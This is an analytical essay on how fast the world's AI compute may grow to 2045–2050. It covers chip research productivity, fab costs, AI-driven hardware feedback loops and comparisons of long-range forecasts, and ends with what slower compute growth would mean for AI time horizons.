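Before the AI boom, chip sales were growing too slowly to fund the old rate of growth in research effort for long. World sales rose from $204.4bn in 2000 to $440.4bn in 2020, or 3.9% a year without adjusting for inflation, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's factbook (SIA 2021). If companies had spent a constant share of sales on research and engineers' pay had risen 3% a year, research effort would have grown only about 1% a year.

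AI brings in much more money. In Nesov's revised forecast, spending grows 1.1x a year after inflation. If research keeps its share of that spending and engineers' pay rises 1% a year faster than prices, research effort can grow about 8% a year. If spending grows only 1.05x a year, the rate without Nesov's one-off gain, research effort can grow about 4% a year. Either rate would be enough for Dean's 1.2x.

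Todd's objection is a bigger problem for Nesov's original estimate, which combined flat spending with price-performance gains of 1.4x a year. Flat spending would leave research effort roughly flat. With a β of 0.2, price-performance would then improve by an average of 1.23x a year from 2028 to 2050.

The jump in spending before 2028 could also speed up chip progress for some years afterwards. One participant in the discussion expected unusually large gains in price-performance by 2030 as extra research on AI chips paid off.

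### How far to trust the equation

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the research, argues that the need for more researchers is unsurprising. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in 1970. Doubling density now is a far bigger step than it was then, and there is no strong reason to expect the same number of people to manage it. On this view, economists shouldn't treat exponential growth as the default, even though it is an easy assumption to write down.

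That is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't weaken Todd's objection. Dean and Nesov's arguments require exponential growth, and somebody has to pay for the research that produces it, whether or not such growth is natural.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that β is estimated from one long period in which research and density both grew, so the equation's prediction for a slowdown in research is an extrapolation. Research also produces other improvements, such as lower power use and better memory, but Bloom and colleagues measure only density. Some gains credited to research may come from production experience, as in Wright's law. If so, slower research growth would matter less and slower production growth would matter more.

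The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress from the same starting point. In practice some would duplicate each other's work. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.75, they found that research productivity fell 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. This adjustment changes how quickly chip progress responds to research, but the long-run prediction is still 10%, because growth remains proportional to the growth of research effort.

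A constant β also doesn't allow for physical limits. As transistors approach the size of a few atoms, extra research may achieve much less than it has in the past. Imec's roadmap has density growing 1.10x a year, which is already below the starting point in the table. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* attributes much of the recent slowdown in computing power to the unsustainable growth of chip research. This is compatible with the physical explanation, since the end of easy voltage reductions is one reason each further gain takes more research.

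### More expensive factories

New processes also need more expensive factories. Under an old industry rule named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or grows 1.19x a year. A leading-edge factory now costs roughly $20bn. If the rule held for another 20 years, a leading-edge factory would cost $640bn, nearly as much as the four largest cloud companies combined planned to invest in 2026.

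Part of the increase comes from building larger factories, which doesn't make each wafer more expensive. The rest comes from additional manufacturing steps and from machines such as EUV scanners. TSMC's 2 nm process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3 nm process, but according to press reports, the price of a wafer is 10 to 50% higher. Each transistor therefore costs between about 4% less and 30% more than on the 3 nm process.

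Either way, the cost per area rises when chipmakers move to the new process, whereas it would have to fall by 15% a year to reconcile Dean's and Nesov's figures. It can fall for a while as equipment ages, but it rises again with each new generation.

High costs also reduce the number of companies that can compete. About 25 companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so at scale today. With so few companies, one company's decision to invest cautiously can limit the world's supply.

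### When AI does the research

If AI systems could do chip research, the industry could expand its research effort without hiring more people. The AI systems would design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this the chip technology loop. It also describes a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build factories that make chips for more AI and robots.

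Whether the first loop accelerates depends on how many times output doubles when research input doubles. If output doubles more than once, each doubling of research more than doubles the available AI labour, and the next doubling arrives sooner. If it doubles less than once, each round adds less than the one before and growth slows.

Davidson and colleagues estimate from historical data that each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. This is close to what Bloom and colleagues found, since 1/β is also five. To see why it implies acceleration, suppose that AI does all chip research and that the amount of research is proportional to the performance of chips. Replacing S with A in the equation gives

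growth rate = α × A^(1 − β)

With a β of 0.2, every doubling of performance multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the first doubling took three years, the second would take about 21 months and the third one year. The equation reaches infinite performance after about seven years, so some other limit has to take over before then.

Laboratories and equipment are one such limit. AI can multiply the thinking that goes into research, but someone still has to build and test prototypes. If thinking contributes half of the research input, the five doublings become 2.5, and the loop still accelerates. The loop slows down if thinking contributes less than a fifth.

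Davidson and colleagues expect the return to fall, though probably not below one, because AI supplies only thinking and chips are getting closer to physical limits. They give rough odds for each loop once AI has fully automated the work in it.

| Loop | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips | about 65% | about 1 million times |
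| Chip production | Building new factories | about 80% | about 100,000 times on Earth |

Production has the better odds because doubling the number of robots and machines roughly doubles what they can build. Any improvement in the robots' design makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. These odds don't account for regulation or conflict. They come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which Davidson and colleagues call a rough research note, saying they are less confident than usual in its methods.

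### Models that include the whole economy

AI could also speed up compute growth by growing the economy. Davidson's earlier takeoff model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connect AI progress to the budgets that pay for it. In both models, AI systems trained with more compute can do a larger share of tasks, including some in hardware and software research. GATE then feeds part of the extra output back into chips, data centres and research. It allows for diminishing returns to research and the extra cost of expanding quickly.

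GATE's results imply far larger budgets than those discussed so far. Yearly investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model. Economic growth during automation could be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

Faster economic growth would make high compute growth easier to pay for. If the economy grew 6% a year, which is the bottom of GATE's range, AI spending that grew 1.2x a year would take 11% of world output in 2050 instead of a quarter. Spending that grew 1.3x a year would still take 77%.

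These results are more useful for understanding how the feedback works than for forecasting its size. Under GATE's default settings, a single planner makes the investment decisions, knowing that AI will eventually be able to do every task. This planner immediately invests almost $20 trillion a year in AI, roughly 27 times what the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. In GATE, AI can also replace human workers without robots or other equipment. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

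*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Dean's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, leaves out these hardware loops. It models only AI's effect on software research and notes that automated hardware research and chip production have longer lead times. One of the forecasters thought even a year might be enough for automated hardware work and production to make a substantial difference. This was one reason he put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

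### Partial automation

Dean's forecast assumes that no AI reaches broadly human-level abilities, so it excludes full automation of chip research. But AI could do a large part of that research without such abilities.

Suppose that AI gradually takes over half of chip research by 2045 and does it at almost no cost. If people still have to do the other half, research output per person can at most double. Over 17 years, that doubling is equivalent to research effort growing by an extra 4% a year. In the earlier table, research growth would rise from 3% to 7%, and total compute growth from 1.56x to 1.64x. This gain could offset a slowdown in research budgets, but it is much smaller than the feedback models predict after full automation.

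Chip designers already use some AI, though its measured effects are modest. Google uses AlphaChip, an AI system, to arrange blocks of circuitry on its AI chips. In 2024 Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts for one generation needed about 6% less wire than its engineers' layouts. Independent researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had tested Google's published method in 2023 and found that older techniques often did better. Google replied that the researchers had not trained the system properly. Even if Google's figure is right, 6% less wire improves a chip's computing speed by much less than a year of normal progress does.

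Google made a similar claim in May 2025 about AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves code. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and engineers confirmed that the new circuit worked. But Google said its ordinary design software had found the same saving at a later stage, so the chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

Nvidia researchers tested language models more broadly in 2025 with 783 hardware design and checking problems. The best models solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first try. AI coding has improved a lot since then, so that score is a poor guide to what newer models can do. A higher score would show that AI can write more of a chip's code, but the effect on Dean's forecast depends on whether the finished chips do more computing per square millimetre.

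Company claims about working time are more impressive. In 2022 Dally said that Nvidia used to need about ten people for most of a year to adapt its standard cells to a new manufacturing process, and that AI could do most of the job in a few days on a couple of graphics processors. This frees engineers for other work, but the new cells are useful only once the manufacturing process is ready.

### Delays that faster research leaves in place

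AI developers can test a change to an algorithm on computers they already own, but chip researchers have to make something physical, and a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to pass through a factory. AI could choose better experiments and run many at once, but it would still have to wait for the results of one round before planning the next. Davidson and colleagues also expect chip research to be automated later than AI software research, because the tasks are more varied and specialists often learn their craft directly from each other.

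A finished invention then has to reach the factories. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but a better EUV machine has to be built, shipped and installed first. Intel received its first High-NA EUV machine at the end of 2023 but didn't use such machines in high-volume production until 2026. Faster research would therefore improve chip design before it improved manufacturing, and Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that better design can provide only about another tenfold gain.

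Construction times similarly slow the production loop. If chipmakers doubled their factory capacity with each round of construction, two-year rounds would give 1.41x growth a year and three-year rounds 1.26x. These rates are close to Dean's 1.3x. Robots could raise growth above these rates by building faster or by more than doubling capacity in each round, but supplies of mirrors, chemicals and power stations would have to grow to match.

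Davidson and colleagues expect such delays to shrink as AI improves. They point out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day, so nature can very quickly produce matter that computes. They accept that this doesn't show factories could make programmable chips as quickly.

Faster research also can't push conventional chips past their physical limits. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 41-fold gain in energy efficiency after 2028. Even if AI achieved all of it by 2045, efficiency would improve by an average of only 1.24x a year. Their higher estimate would allow 1.37x. To exceed that rate for the whole period, AI would have to make something like reversible computing practical, and building the factories for it would still take years.

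## What long-range compute forecasts assume

Three published models project compute into the 2040s in enough detail to compare with Dean's 1.56x. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then estimated when someone could afford it. In 2023 Epoch AI built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which estimates the training compute required from how language models improve with scale. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projected the world's total stock of AI chips to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits those chips could run.

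### Growth rates for the 2030s and 2040s

The next table shows their assumptions as yearly growth factors. The figures for Cotra and the Direct Approach are for the largest training run, while Shiller's are for the world's stock of compute. For Dean, the middle columns show chip production and compute per area.

| Forecast | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute, 2030s | Compute, 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
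| Cotra | 1.41x until about 2042, then 1.03x | 1.32x | 1.87x | 1.47x |
| Direct Approach | about 3x until the early 2030s, then 1.03x | at least 1.26x until about 2046 | at least 1.3x | at least 1.2x |
| Shiller, moderate | 1.39x until 2032, then flat | 1.30x until 2033, 1.15x until 2038, then flat | 1.44x | 1.03x |
| Shiller, rather optimistic | 1.38x until 2035, then flat | 1.32x until 2040, then flat | 1.72x | 1.10x |
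| Shiller, highly optimistic | 1.28x until 2041, then flat | 1.59x until 2031, 1.41x until 2041, then flat | 1.85x | 1.20x |
| Dean | 1.3x (production) | 1.2x (per area) | 1.56x | 1.56x |
| Nesov | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.54x | 1.54x |

Compute grows so fast in Cotra's forecast because spending rises for so long. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1bn in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's GDP. For the United States, the cost would reach that limit around 2042, at about $400bn for a single run. If the run used its chips for three months of their four-year working life, the company would need more than $6 trillion of hardware.

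The Direct Approach reaches its spending limit sooner. Spending on the largest run grows by 146 to 246% a year at first, then slows as it approaches a fixed share of world output, after which it can grow only as fast as the world economy. The middle of Epoch AI's range for that share is about 0.14%, or roughly $200bn in the early 2030s. A run that expensive would also require trillions of dollars of hardware, and Nesov thought even a $770bn system would be impossible in those years without far more capable AI.

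Hardware then provides nearly all the growth. The Direct Approach combines the ordinary improvement of graphics chips with gains from specialising them for AI, which add about 1.26x a year, up to 250x in total. The table includes only the specialisation gains, so the model's total is higher while ordinary chips keep improving. The model also assumes that companies keep chips longer when progress slows. They keep a chip for three years if new chips improve 30% a year, but for 12 years if new chips stop improving, which gives a one-time fourfold increase in the computing a dollar buys over the chip's life.

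Shiller's scenarios mostly differ in when progress stops. In the moderate one, yearly spending on chips reaches about $1 trillion in 2032 and chips stop improving in 2038. The stock keeps growing slowly into the 2040s because new chips still replace older, slower ones. In the highly optimistic scenario, spending reaches $5 trillion and a dollar buys 512 times as much computing by 2041. In two lower scenarios, which the table leaves out, the stock grows 1.18x and 1.03x a year in the 2030s.

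From 2030 to 2050, compute grows an average of 1.22x a year in Shiller's moderate scenario and 1.49x in the highly optimistic one. Over those 20 years, even Shiller's most optimistic scenario is slower than Dean's 1.56x. But up to 2045, where Dean and Nesov's forecast ends, the highly optimistic scenario averages 1.67x and the rather optimistic one 1.51x, so Dean's figure is optimistic by Shiller's standards but not extreme.

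The forecast rates for the 2030s all rest at least partly on judgement. Cotra chose hers by judgement alone. Epoch AI measured past growth in spending on training runs and took economic growth from an OECD projection. But it got the specialisation rate from a poll of its own staff and called its spending limit tentative. Shiller started from Nvidia's reported sales and guessed the rest, including the dates when growth stops. He gives no single scenario much weight, and he treats them all as lower bounds because they leave out any help AI might give in improving hardware.

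The three models also don't assume, as Dean and Nesov do, that AI disappoints. Cotra and Epoch AI wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive, so they allowed for companies spending enormous sums to build it. If AI earns too little to justify those sums, their spending rates are a poor guide to the 2030s, and only their hardware rates are useful for checking the 1.56x estimate. Cotra's rate for compute per dollar is 1.32x a year, below Nesov's 1.4x. Combining Cotra's rate with Nesov's 1.1x for spending gives compute growth of 1.45x a year.

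### What forecasters expect after 2030

Forecasters agree much more about the years before 2030 than about the years after. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute, investment and energy use can all keep growing exponentially until 2030, unless something like a change in investor sentiment interrupts that growth.

In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, and Edelman, who leads its data work, expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest runs when they spoke. Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from 5x a year to between 2.5x and 3x, because companies wouldn't want to keep lengthening training runs. A run that takes six months delays the work of turning the model into a product.

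After 2030 they expected longer lead times to hold growth back. By Edelman's rule of thumb, the first tenfold expansion takes a year and each later one takes a year longer than the last. The first three take six years in total, which roughly covers the period to 2031. Continuing the sequence gives these growth rates:

| Tenfold expansion | Years it takes | Approximate period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
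| Fourth | 4 | 2031–2035 | 1.78x |
| Fifth | 5 | 2035–2040 | 1.58x |
| Sixth | 6 | 2040–2046 | 1.47x |

The average over these 15 years is 1.58x a year, almost the same as Dean's 1.56x. Edelman called the numbers "very approximate", and starting the sequence a step earlier or later would change the average. Still, the rule gives a similar rate without any of Dean's assumptions about fabs or chip design. If the rule holds, growth will slow throughout the period, so a constant 1.56x would be too low in the early 2030s and too high in the 2040s.

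Sevilla and Edelman applied the rule less strictly themselves. When estimating when AI might do all cognitive work, one of them guessed that by 2034 companies might train models with 100 times as much compute as at the end of the decade, which would mean growth of more than 3x a year. In the future they thought most likely, AI can do every cognitive task by about 2035, the economy grows 10% a year, and hundreds of millions of robots are at work by 2038. Edelman said her forecasting "fails" by 2040, and neither would seriously estimate how much power AI would use by then.

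This was the scenario they thought most likely, but they also considered slower ones. Sevilla put his median perhaps a decade later because he could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. They also disagreed with GATE's assumption that investors will pay far in advance for the benefits they expect. Edelman thought investors would commit perhaps ten times AI's current yearly revenue, so spending could grow quickly only while revenue did.

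In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Dean's colleagues project slower growth in the leading company's compute and research staff than they did for *AI 2027*. Together these changes delay their forecast for highly capable AI programmers by about a year. The same paper suggests expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has. That rule would support extrapolating the boom in AI chip sales, which began in 2022, to about 2030. The price of computing has fallen since the 1940s, so the rule gives much more support for extrapolating that trend over 20 years.

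The forecasters disagree most about whether the world Dean described will exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that nobody will have built AGI by 2050 at about 6%. His colleague Eli Lifland's 90th percentile for fully automated coding is 2085, which leaves more than a 10% chance that even this narrower milestone comes after 2050. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming people was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. A forecast of 1.56x for a world without AGI can therefore be sound even if AGI arrives and compute grows much faster.

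### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 1.32x as much computing each year, which has been about right so far. In Epoch AI's sales data, an H100-equivalent cost about $38,000 in early 2022, when companies bought it as several older A100 chips, and about $13,000 on average in the third quarter of 2025. A dollar therefore bought 1.36x as much computing each year, before adjusting for inflation. Part of that improvement reflects Google and Amazon getting their own chips cheaply, and the comparison covers only three and a half years.

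Cotra's spending forecast was less accurate. Sevilla and Edelman think xAI used about 80,000 chips to train Grok 3, one of the largest models of early 2025. At Nesov's installed cost of $45,000 each, that is $3.6bn of equipment. If the equipment lasts four years, using it for three months would cost about $225m, well below the $1bn Cotra forecast, although this leaves out electricity and staff.

Cotra set the starting level of spending too high, but she set its early growth too low, at 1.41x a year after 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. That figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, but it shows how quickly budgets are rising. If the cost of the largest run grows from $225 million at Nesov's rate of 2.35x a year, it will overtake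 Cotra's forecast in about 2028.

Other long-range models also underestimated the boom. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that both compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected in his takeoff model. Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings, and predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

The Direct Approach shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of past data. Epoch AI first assumed that spending on the largest run would grow 34–91% a year, based on the very largest past runs. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs and raised the range to 146–246%. At the middle of the old range, spending would have reached its limit around 2039 instead of in the early 2030s. Such a change can shift a forecast for the 2030s far more than any disagreement between Dean and Nesov.

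The recent forecast with the best record covers a much shorter period. In April 2025, Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's chip counts provide a direct test of this projection.

| Date | Dean's path (millions of H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
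| End of September 2025 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| End of December 2027 | 100 | |

The first column shows Dean's path, calculated backwards from 100 million at 2.25x a year. The second adds up Epoch AI's median estimates of quarterly sales. This count started about a tenth below Dean's path and was slightly above it six months later. It doesn't subtract retired chips, and it leaves out some manufacturers before 2024, when their sales were small.

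Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so it was probably about 21 million at the end of that year. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, yearly sales would have to grow only 1.95x a year. If they grow 3.3x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured since 2022, the stock will pass 100 million in the first half of 2027. If they grow 2.5x a year, the slower rate since 2024, it will pass 100 million in the second half.

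Dean's success supports his method of counting chips, packaging and memory. However, he could base his 2027 forecast on factories and orders that already existed, while the 1.3x figure for chip production after 2028 depends on factories that nobody has planned yet.

Shiller's starting point already looks low. He took yearly spending on AI chips to be about $100bn in 2025, but Epoch AI's data show roughly $135bn in the first nine months alone. He also assumed Nvidia supplied about 80% of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI puts its share at just over 60%. Correcting these figures would raise the amount of compute in every scenario but hardly affect the growth rates after 2030.

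### What the growth rate means for AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect what AI can do. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 3.3x a year.

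Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is how much better algorithms stretch it. The model doesn't specify the function F in advance. In the second part, companies improve algorithms by running experiments, and further improvements may get harder to find:

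yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues used the same kind of equation for chip research, with researchers in place of experiments. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

Slower compute growth therefore has two effects. Companies have less compute for training, and they also improve their algorithms more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates, F must be a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The result is

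growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where the growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use almost the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The relationship flattened slightly for the largest models. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

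One forecast of the effect of a slowdown uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that compute then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that compute per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than the past trend would suggest. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If chips also improve more slowly than they did before 2025, all these delays get longer.

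We can use the same equation to compare Dean's 1.56x with a slower 1.25x. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so c is about 1. The table assumes that research compute grows as fast as the world's supply, that a working month has 21 days, and, only for illustration, that AI can do one-day tasks in 2028.

| Compute growth | Time for the horizon to double | Time to go from one day to one month | Horizon in 2045 |
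|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56x | 1.6 years | 7 years | about 7–8 working years |
| 1.44x | 1.9 years | 8 years | about 2 working years |
| 1.25x | 3.1 years | 14 years | about 2 working months |

If compute grew 1.25x a year instead of 1.56x, AI would take twice as long to reach each milestone after 2028. By 2045, it could handle a project that takes a person two months, compared with most of a decade at 1.56x.

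These differences depend on the assumption that experiments limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model, so adding human or AI researchers doesn't speed up progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. In an appendix, they add researchers and find that the main result still holds if growth in research labour slows along with compute. If research labour keeps growing quickly, perhaps because AI provides it, a compute slowdown matters less.

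Algorithms could instead keep improving at roughly 3.5x a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate for the past, no matter how slowly compute grows. Their figures then imply that the time horizon would grow 2.3x a year (doubling in about 10 months) if compute grew 1.56x a year, and 2.05x a year (doubling in about 12 months) if compute grew 1.25x. The choice between Dean's rate and a much lower one would then matter fairly little for AI capabilities.

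Sevilla and Edelman, who side with Whitfill and colleagues on this, thought algorithmic progress would most likely slow in proportion to compute, because researchers often complain that they lack compute for experiments. In most simulations from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by contrast, better software provides most of the progress towards AGI. In 38% of the simulations, once AI has fully automated AI research, better judgement about which experiments to run is enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

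Recent data don't fit strict proportionality well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the recent doubling time of METR's measure at about four months, or 8x a year. If c is 1, research compute should also have grown 8x a year, but Epoch AI's estimates for the leading companies suggest about 4x. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely explanation is that companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, which gave a boost that must fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. If so, the faster trend would be another one-off gain, and progress in the 2030s would again depend heavily on how fast compute grows.
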